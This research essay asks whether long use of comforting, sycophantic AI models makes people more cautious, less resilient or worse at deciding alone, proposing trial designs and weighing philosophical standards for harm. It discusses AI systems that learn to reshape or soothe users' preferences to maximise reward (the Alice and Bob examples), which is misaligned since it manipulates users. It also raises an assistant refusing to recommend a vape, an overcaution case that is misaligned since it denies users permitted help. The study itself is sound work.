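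The experts largely agreed that short and long experiments usually find effects in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months 95% of the time. One exception was a YouTube experiment in which people shown fewer "trashy" videos watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks but more after three months.

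This agreement is only mildly reassuring about four-week trials of assistants, because it concerns measures such as viewing time and subscriptions, and nobody has shown that it extends to risk tolerance. Companies often use short-term measures to predict long-term ones, but Sigerson and colleagues say that validating such predictions requires at least some long experiments. Nobody has run long experiments on the dispositions at issue here.

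Companies often keep adding changes to the new version while the holdback group stays on the old one, so a difference between the groups after a year could come from any of those changes, such as a warmer tone, greater accuracy or better memory. Someone in one company's holdback group could also be talking to another company's assistant every evening.

Companies also lose track of people. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* describes an experiment that kept users in the same groups for 78 days but counted anyone who logged out or reset their browser as a new user. The report therefore also gives results for only the accounts and browsers that existed before the experiment. A study of assistants would be more reliable with named participants who had agreed to take tests without the assistant, since a company's logs mostly record what people do while using its product.

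### Randomised encouragement

Researchers can't always decide which assistant people use, but they can encourage a random group to use one. Kirk and colleagues note that major providers now let users choose between friendly and businesslike styles. A company could show a randomly chosen half of its users a message suggesting the friendly style, and show the other half no message.

Comparing people who chose the gentle style with people who didn't would bring back the problem of selection. Researchers instead compare everyone who saw the message with everyone who didn't, and then calculate

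effect of the style = difference in outcome / difference in use

If 50% of the encouraged group and 25% of the others use the gentle style, the difference in use is 0.25. A difference of 0.025 SD in risk tolerance between the groups would then imply an effect of 0.10 SD on the people the message persuaded. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses the same calculation to estimate how reminder videos affected the people who saw them, including in later weeks.

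The calculation is valid only if the message affects people solely by changing which style they use. It would be wrong if the words "Would you like a gentler assistant?" made Hanna think of herself as fragile. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who would have chosen the gentle style anyway, and they may be the ones the style affects most.

An encouragement design costs little per participant but needs a very large sample. Detecting an effect of 0.025 SD takes 16 times as many people as detecting one of 0.10 SD, so only a company with millions of users could easily run such a study.

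### Model changes and outages

When a company changes an assistant for its own reasons, researchers can study what happens to the assistant's users. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that some users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites OpenAI's notices of January and February 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

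If researchers had been testing people's risk tolerance every month since early 2025, they could have compared ChatGPT users with users of other assistants before and after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. This would have removed any influence that affected both groups equally. But the two models differed in much more than how comforting they were, and the people most attached to GPT-4o could pay to get it back. Some were also upset at losing it, which could have changed their answers.

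People don't always know which model they are talking to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* quotes a post saying that ChatGPT may switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation. A model's tendency to comfort users probably matters most in those conversations.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined whether each update to the GPT models on WildChat, a service that collects people's conversations with chatbots, made those conversations less varied in their concepts. All six analyses of the most active 1% of users pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The analyses also can't show how varied people's ideas were when they weren't talking to a chatbot.

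Even switching models by choice can disrupt people's habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way they phrased requests had settled with the old model but became more varied again with the new one, much like a newcomer's. A change in users after an update may therefore reflect novelty, regardless of how the new model handles comfort.

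Outages are useful because users don't choose them, but most are too short to work as a washout, and people can use another assistant while they wait. An outage of a few hours could show how well Hanna decides on a day without help, but not whether months of help had changed her.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each is

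*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² = 15.68/*d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires 1,568 people per group. Real trials need more because their measures are noisy and some participants drop out. The table applies the adjustments one after another.

| Assumption added | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.10 SD, perfect measure, no dropout | 1,568 |
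| Measure has a reliability of 0.6 | about 2,610 |
| Scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.5 | 1,960 |
| 30% of people drop out | 2,800 |

The second row divides 1,568 by 0.6 to allow for noise. Adjusting for people's starting scores removes a quarter of the remaining variation, because 1 − 0.5² is 0.75. The researchers have to recruit 2,800 people to have 1,960 left at the end.

Two groups of 2,800 total 5,600 people, more than twice as many as in Kirk's trial. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people because they were looking for effects of at least 0.3 SD. Halving the effect from 0.1 to 0.05 SD would increase the required sample from 2,800 to 11,200 people per group, a much larger change than any in the table.

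A 30% dropout rate may be optimistic for a year-long trial. In Folk and Dunn's year-long study, 46% of participants completed all four surveys. If the same share finished a trial, each group would need about 4,300 people.

### Measuring the change

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure a disposition, but an assistant could change how people use the scale. Suppose Hanna rates her willingness to take risks at 6 out of 10 in January and at 4 in December. She may have become more cautious, or she may have read so many stories from the assistant about people quitting their jobs that she now rates the same willingness as a 4.

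Researchers can check whether Hanna's use of the scale has shifted by asking her to rate some invented people as well. If she gives a man who lends his savings to a friend a 7 in January and a 5 in December, it has shifted. This check isn't perfect, because she may judge herself and other people by different standards.

Records of real decisions avoid the problem. With permission, researchers could look at how people invest their pensions or whether they apply for a new job. But such decisions are rare and depend on opportunity. If nobody offers Hanna a job all year, her record can't show whether she would have taken one.

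Friends and relatives can also report on a participant. Hanna's sister knows whether Hanna still puts off difficult calls, and the months of soothing replies Hanna received haven't influenced her sister's answers. But her sister may use the same kind of assistant, and she sees only part of Hanna's life. The most convincing result would be a change that appears in tests, records and other people's reports.

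Repeated testing can change people's results because they learn the tricks of a task, get bored with it, or start to think about their decisions when someone keeps asking about them. A comparison group removes the average effect of practice. To find out whether testing also interferes with the treatment, researchers could test a random subset of each group only at the start and the end.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss avoiding questionnaires by having a model estimate people's traits from what they write to a chatbot. They warn that such estimates are only weak approximations unless researchers validate them carefully. The estimates would also be a poor measure of unaided behaviour, since the person is using the assistant at the time.

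### Dropout and silent updates

Dropout can bias a trial as well as shrink it. Suppose an extra 5% of the comfort group leaves, and those who leave are on average 1 SD bolder than those who stay. Even if the assistant had no effect, the comfort group would then look 0.05 SD more timid, which is half the effect the trial is designed to detect.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 9% of the people who started dropped out before the end of the month, with no clear difference between the groups. In Zhao's experiment, however, one group lost many more people than the other. Researchers should therefore pay people for taking the tests whether or not they still use the assistant, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

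The assistant may also change during the study. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents, run in May and again in June 2026 with the same procedure and the same named version of GPT-4o. It found a strong effect in all eight May runs and none in the eight June runs. The paper argues that the only plausible explanation is an unannounced change to the model. This is one case, but a company would have many chances to make such a change during a year-long trial.

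Researchers can keep the model from changing during a trial by running an open model on their own computers, as Kirk and colleagues did. But a model that doesn't change for a year will fall behind commercial ones, and participants may start using those. If they hold half their conversations elsewhere and the effect halves as a result, the trial will need four times as many people. Researchers could instead update both versions on the same day and send them the same test questions every week, to check that they still differ in how much comfort they offer and in little else.

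### Several outcomes and different users

If a trial has three independent main outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Dividing the significance threshold by three corrects for this but raises the required sample by a third, from 2,800 to about 3,740 per group. Researchers also need to name their main outcomes in advance. Otherwise, they could measure thirty outcomes and report only the two that changed.

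Studies that look beyond the average effect can produce unreliable findings if they compare subgroups badly, as Li and colleagues warn. If a study compares enough subgroups, one will seem to have been harmed just by chance. It would be better to choose one comparison in advance and have a good reason for choosing it.

The best candidate for dividing participants into subgroups is whether they were timid or bold at the start. If an agreeable assistant made the timid half 0.10 SD more timid and the bold half 0.10 SD bolder, the two effects would differ by 0.20 SD. Detecting that difference takes no more people than detecting an average effect of 0.10 SD. Timid people often score closer to the average on a second test anyway, so researchers would have to compare them with equally timid people who used a neutral version of the assistant.

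Simulated users can't replace real ones in these studies. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which one language model plays the user and another the assistant. These cost little and expose nobody to harm, but the simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can fall back on stereotypes. Nobody knows how much of a nudge's effect on a real person lasts until the next day, so a simulation can only reproduce the assumptions built into the model playing the user. Simulations would be more useful before a trial, to check that the comfort version of the assistant consistently favors comfort across hundreds of conversations.

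### Privacy and safety

Most long-term records of how people use assistants belong to the companies that run them. Mitchell and colleagues call for policies that would let public researchers and companies share what they know. In the meantime, people can donate their chat histories, though volunteers may differ from other users.

A year of conversations reveals a lot about a person. Hanna might agree to share hers in January and then, in March, describe a quarrel or an illness she would never have agreed to share. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers ask again as the study goes on. Hanna's sister also appears in these conversations and hasn't agreed to anything. A trial could reduce the problem by storing only labels and scores for each conversation, such as its topic and how comforting the replies were.

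People who know that researchers are recording them may also avoid mentioning the problems they would normally seek comfort for. This is another reason to keep as little of the text as possible.

Researchers can't tell participants exactly what the study is testing, since people who knew their assistant favoured safe options might resist it. But researchers can say beforehand that the versions differ in how they give advice, and explain the difference at the end. Kirk's trial gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and an explanation and further resources when they left. They used the button only for technical problems.

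A longer trial would also need rules for stopping. An independent committee could compare symptoms of depression and anxiety between the groups every few months, and end the comfort version if its users were clearly doing worse. The committee should set the dates and the threshold beforehand, because the more often it looks, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If the trial stopped early, though, it could not measure the effects of the full period of use.

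Individuals need protection sooner than that. If someone's symptoms become severe, the researchers should offer help and move them to the neutral version, but still count them in their original group. Excluding people at high risk from the start would be safer, but researchers would then learn little about the users they worry about most.

### A twelve-month protocol

A trial that combined the best of these designs could recruit 11,250 adults who already used an assistant several times a week. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups of 3,750. For a year, all participants would have free use of the same assistant, built on an open model that the researchers controlled. The assistant would have a comfort version, which would lean toward the safer or easier option, and a neutral version, which would not. Both versions would follow the same rules on medical emergencies, abuse and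 self-harm.

| Months | Long-exposure group | Short-exposure group | Neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral version | Neutral version | Neutral version |
| 2 to 8 | Comfort version | Neutral version | Neutral version |
| 9 | Comfort version | Comfort version | Neutral version |
| 10 to 12 | Neutral version | Neutral version | Neutral version |

Everyone would take tests without AI at the end of months 1, 9, 10 and 12. The researchers would measure risk tolerance with a combined score from questionnaires, reported habits and several tasks, including a gamble with part of the participant's own payment. For resilience, they would calculate stressor reactivity from monthly reports of stressful events and symptoms. To measure decision style, they would set practical problems with money at stake and let people decide at once, postpone, or pay for advice. A friend or relative would rate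 each participant at the start and the end.

The main comparison would be between the long-exposure and neutral groups at the end of month 12, three months after the last comforting reply. This is a demanding test because, if *r* is 0.99, a difference of 0.10 SD at that point would have been about 0.25 SD when the comfort version ended. The test in month 10 would help identify changes that lasted for weeks but not for months.

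The trial includes a short-exposure group to test whether the effect grows with exposure. If *r* is 0.99, this group would change less than a third as much as the long-exposure group. The trial could reliably detect that difference only if the full effect of long exposure were about 0.14 SD or more. If both groups changed by the same amount, a few early replies would explain the change better than accumulation would.

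To study agreement instead of caution, the researchers could keep the same timetable and replace the comfort version with one that sided with the user. They would then mainly measure whether timid and bold people had moved further apart.

A negative result would mean little unless the participants used the assistant regularly and the comfort version made them choose the safer or easier option more often while they were using it. Otherwise, the trial would show only that its nudges were too weak.

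The trial would count against the hypothesis if both conditions held and the 95% confidence intervals at month 12 excluded a change of 0.10 SD in the feared direction on all three outcomes. If comfort has no lasting effect and the assumptions used for the sample size are right, the trial would have about a 90% chance of excluding such a change on each outcome, and roughly a 73% chance of excluding it on all three if they are independent. Smaller effects, or effects that take years to appear, would still be possible, but it would be hard to claim that eight months of comforting replies typically leave people noticeably more timid, less resilient or less able to decide alone.

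## When a change in the user counts as harm

Suppose such a trial finds that a comforting assistant makes people more cautious. Hanna, who has used it for a year, no longer applies for better jobs. Owen, a compulsive gambler who has also used it, now bets far less. Their risk tolerance fell by the same amount, but most people would say the assistant hurt Hanna and helped Owen.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat a change in behaviour as disempowering in itself. They ask whether people are acting on their own values, but this test is hard to apply if the assistant may have changed those values too.

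### Before and after

The simplest standard is to judge a change by what the person wanted before using the assistant. Hanna wanted a better job in January, so by this standard the change harmed her. Owen's change helped him if he had been trying to quit betting, but it harmed him if he saw betting as the best part of his week, even if the change saved his house.

Holding people to their earlier preferences also leaves them no room to change their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants built to do this would anchor users to old values and, if widely used, could slow changes in society's values.

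Judging a change by the user's later preferences avoids that problem, but the test is too easy to pass. Owen is relieved to have stopped, and Hanna is glad to no longer be competing for promotion, so both count as better off. Any change would pass as long as the assistant also led the user to approve of the result.

### Sour grapes

Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) explains why a changed person's approval proves so little. A fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. Keeping the grapes from him now frustrates none of his wants, but his indifference can't justify it, because he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what seems possible. The adjustment happens without the person noticing, so Hanna couldn't rule it out by asking herself whether it had happened.

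Unlike the fox, she could still get what she wanted, since nobody has put the better jobs out of reach. But if months of cautious replies convinced her that no good firm would hire her, she might stop wanting those jobs because she thought she couldn't get them. She might also come to approve of staying because she stayed. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak.

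Adjusting to circumstances can also be sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences formed this way are fully rational. Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that people who deliberately reshape their wants end up with coherent preferences, while people with sour grapes do not. If Hanna no longer wants the job but still longs for the pay and the more interesting work, her preferences don't fit together, which is a reason for suspicion.

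LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the philosopher Serene Khader's stricter definition, under which a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions bad for flourishing, and would not have arisen in good ones. Khader also warns that outsiders easily mistake a reasonable trade-off for an adaptive preference. Hanna, for example, may want security because her mother is ill.

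### Informed reflection and capability

Another standard is what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them calmly. Owen would probably want to bet less if he saw his losses added up. Hanna might learn that small firms fail less often than she feared and start applying again, or she might find that she really prefers a quiet life. This standard gives sensible answers, but nobody can observe the preferences it relies on. If Hanna thinks this through with the assistant, the assistant also influences which facts she considers.

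*Constructive Alignment* offers a version that is easier to measure, in which people judge the whole period by the preferences they hold at the end. That brings back the problem with later preferences, so the paper adds other limits. One caps how far preferences may shift relative to a baseline such as minimal intervention. But the paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, where leaving someone alone may cause the harm. A strict cap could stop an assistant from helping Owen.

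Under an objective standard, harm depends on how people's lives go instead of on their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen's version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, includes both what people achieve and what they are effectively free to achieve, which Sen calls capability. Owen gains on both counts if he can pay his rent again. Hanna has lost capability if she can no longer face an interview, but not if she could apply but would rather not. Hanna's two cases are hard to tell apart because, as LibreTexts points out, a person may have an opportunity and wrongly believe that she doesn't.

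*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a similar test for cases where AI shapes preferences. The test is whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should decide what goes on such a list.

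| Standard | Owen bets less | Hanna stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Helped if he wanted to quit, harmed if he didn't | Harmed |
| Later preferences | Helped | Helped |
| Informed reflection | Probably helped | Depends on what she would want if she knew the odds |
| Capability | Helped | Harmed if she is no longer able to apply |

The case for harm is strongest when a change is harmful by several standards. If Hanna wanted a better job in January, would still want one if she knew the odds, and can no longer bring herself to apply, her contentment is only weak evidence that she hasn't been harmed.

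### The debate about nudges

Governments faced these questions before AI developers did. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended measures that steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise, such as automatic enrolment in a pension. Their test was whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes cases where the test works. Luke wants to take his heart medicine and is glad of text messages reminding him. Ted wishes he didn't smoke and quits after seeing graphic warnings. If Owen wants to stop gambling, he is like Ted.

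Mary's case is harder because she would be equally happy with a cheap or an expensive health insurance plan, whichever was the default. Sunstein accepts that the test can't determine which of the two should be the default, although it still excludes any plan she would dislike. If Hanna was undecided in January, she may be like Mary, in which case both a cautious assistant and an encouraging one would pass the test.

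Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that people's approval is stable. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that, just before surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. Thomas's judgment depends on how someone describes the options, so it can't determine which description he should have heard. Sugden also argues that psychology doesn't support the idea that people have stable preferences hidden beneath their errors. If he is right, there may be no single answer to what Hanna would want on informed reflection.

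They also disagree about how many people are like Ted. When Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said they did. Sugden replies that the question was a nudge, because it began by saying that many people believe they do. He would rather count the people who use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button locked about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if every lock came from a different person, that would be under 6% of users a year. But a gambler like Owen may be the least likely to press it.

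Critics also object that nudges are manipulative. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* notes that nudges rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the mistakes they are meant to correct. Automatic enrolment, for example, works partly because people don't get round to opting out. People also can't easily resist an influence they haven't noticed.

Sunstein defends nudges that help people reach their own goals, and compares them to a GPS, which picks the route but not the destination. This defence doesn't cover an assistant that favours safety in every reply, because Hanna never chose safety as her goal. Sunstein is also uncomfortable with nudges that pass his test only by changing what people want, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, when the hero has come to love Big Brother.

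### When an AI can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks what an AI should aim for if its actions can change the user's preferences. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

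They write the value of everything the AI does over a period as

Σₜ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Here *a*ₜ is the AI's action at time *t*, *s*ₜ and *s*ₜ₊₁ are the situations before and after it, and *R*_θ is how much a person in state of mind θ values that step. The difficulty is deciding which θ to use.

Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and values seeing one at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the AI judges each step by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him three scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than showing him none. Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules for choosing which preferences to judge by or for limiting the AI, and find a serious flaw in each.

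| Rule for the AI | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Judge each step by the user's preferences at the time | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Judge everything by the user's final preferences | Gives the AI a free hand to manipulate, since earlier objections don't count |
| Judge everything by the user's initial preferences | Can lock the user into old views, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
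| Judge by the preferences the user would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the user develop better ones, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Use current preferences, but leave them to develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Consider only the next step | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
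| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user |
| Act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could come to hold | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last rule would fail Owen, even though it looks the safest. If one possible version of him loves gambling and would hate to lose the taste for it, the rule forbids the AI to help him stop, no matter how grateful he would be later.

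Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose Owen initially values being steered away from a bet at −100 and, once he has lost the habit of betting, at +100. His numbers now match Bob's, but most people would approve of Owen's change and not Bob's, so developers can't identify harm from the equations alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult moral judgments about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

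### Possible remedies

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would give brief reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it.

This respects users' choices, but many people prefer a sycophantic assistant when offered one, and months of soothing replies might make Hanna less inclined to pick the coach. Letting users commit to a restriction for a limited time would help in some cases. Owen could tell his assistant in the morning not to discuss betting for a month, much as the panic button locks his account. This would protect him on a bad evening without holding him to his old preferences permanently.

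Disclosure would answer part of the objection about manipulation. Hanna wouldn't learn much from a general notice that the assistant tends to favour safe options, because each reply looks reasonable. A monthly count of how often it had advised her to wait would be more useful. Such counts might surprise users, as similar figures surprised the volunteers in Cheng, Lam and colleagues' study, but it is less clear that they would change anyone's habits.

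Developers could also reward assistants for long-term outcomes. Anderson and colleagues suggest reduced regret and progress toward goals, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build measures of long-term change in users into training. However, it is hard to work out which of a hundred replies contributed to Hanna's regret in December. Regret also depends on what she prefers later, so an assistant trained to reduce it could learn to make her content with whatever she had done, as with Alice. Rewarding progress toward the goals she set in January would avoid this, but would penalise the assistant if she changed her mind for good reasons. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends showing such trade-offs openly instead of combining everything into a single reward.

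For some choices, developers can judge an assistant's reply without waiting for the outcome. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide for questions where one option is pleasant now and the other is clearly better in the long run. A reply scores 0 if it clearly recommends the long-term option, 50 if it presents both sides without a recommendation, and 100 if it enthusiastically recommends the pleasant one with a line like "you deserve it". The guide would suit Owen's question about one more bet, but not Hanna's job offer, where neither option is clearly better and the scoring would penalise a fair answer.

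Wang and colleagues propose that assistants should build users' own capacities, for example by helping them see a problem differently, break a task into steps or turn to other people. That would change the field's direction, since 57 of the 60 papers in their sample that built or evaluated emotional-support systems aimed mainly at relief.

They don't want to forbid reliance on AI. They count a decision made with AI as autonomous if

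*V* × *D* × *E* = 1

where *V* is 1 if the user freely sought or endorsed the guidance, *D* is 1 if the user's own goals shaped it, and *E* is 1 if the user evaluated it before acting. Otherwise each is 0, and a single 0 makes the product 0. Hanna could meet all three conditions and still have lost the nerve to decide alone.

### Building resilience is also steering

An assistant that deliberately made Hanna more resilient would be steering her, because it would be influencing her in a consistent direction. For example, when she wants comfort about the quarrel with her sister, it might suggest that she practise the phone call. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, however good its intentions.

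*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants should have a duty to put users' interests first, as some professionals do, and discusses the same objection. If a user asks for the best vape, an assistant with this duty might refuse to recommend one because vaping is unhealthy. The paper replies that the assistant should act as an adviser, not a moral authority, and leave the user free to decide.

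One reply to the objection is that no assistant is neutral. As *Constructive Alignment* argues, any design makes some actions easier and others harder, so an assistant that always comforts Hanna is steering her too. This is true, but it doesn't show that an assistant should steer her toward resilience.

A better reply distinguishes what people can do from what they want. If Hanna learns to get through an awkward call, she can still decide not to ring her sister, but she has much less of a choice if she can't bear the call. So the assistant can offer her practice without telling her to make up with her sister.

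This reply works less well for risk tolerance, because making Hanna bolder would change what she wants. The assistant could instead correct her estimate of how likely a firm is to fail and leave her to decide how much risk to accept.

Building capacity also has drawbacks. Practice is uncomfortable, and on the evening of the quarrel Hanna may only want sympathy. *ComBodied Agents* warns that too much intervention by an assistant can be intrusive or make people dependent, while too little can leave them unsupported. The paper suggests letting users adjust how much initiative the assistant takes. Hanna could decide on a calm day whether she wants it to push her, and reconsider every few months.

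Asking for consent would not help Owen if he never admits he has a problem. That is a serious drawback, but the alternative is to let a company decide which of its customers' wishes to override.
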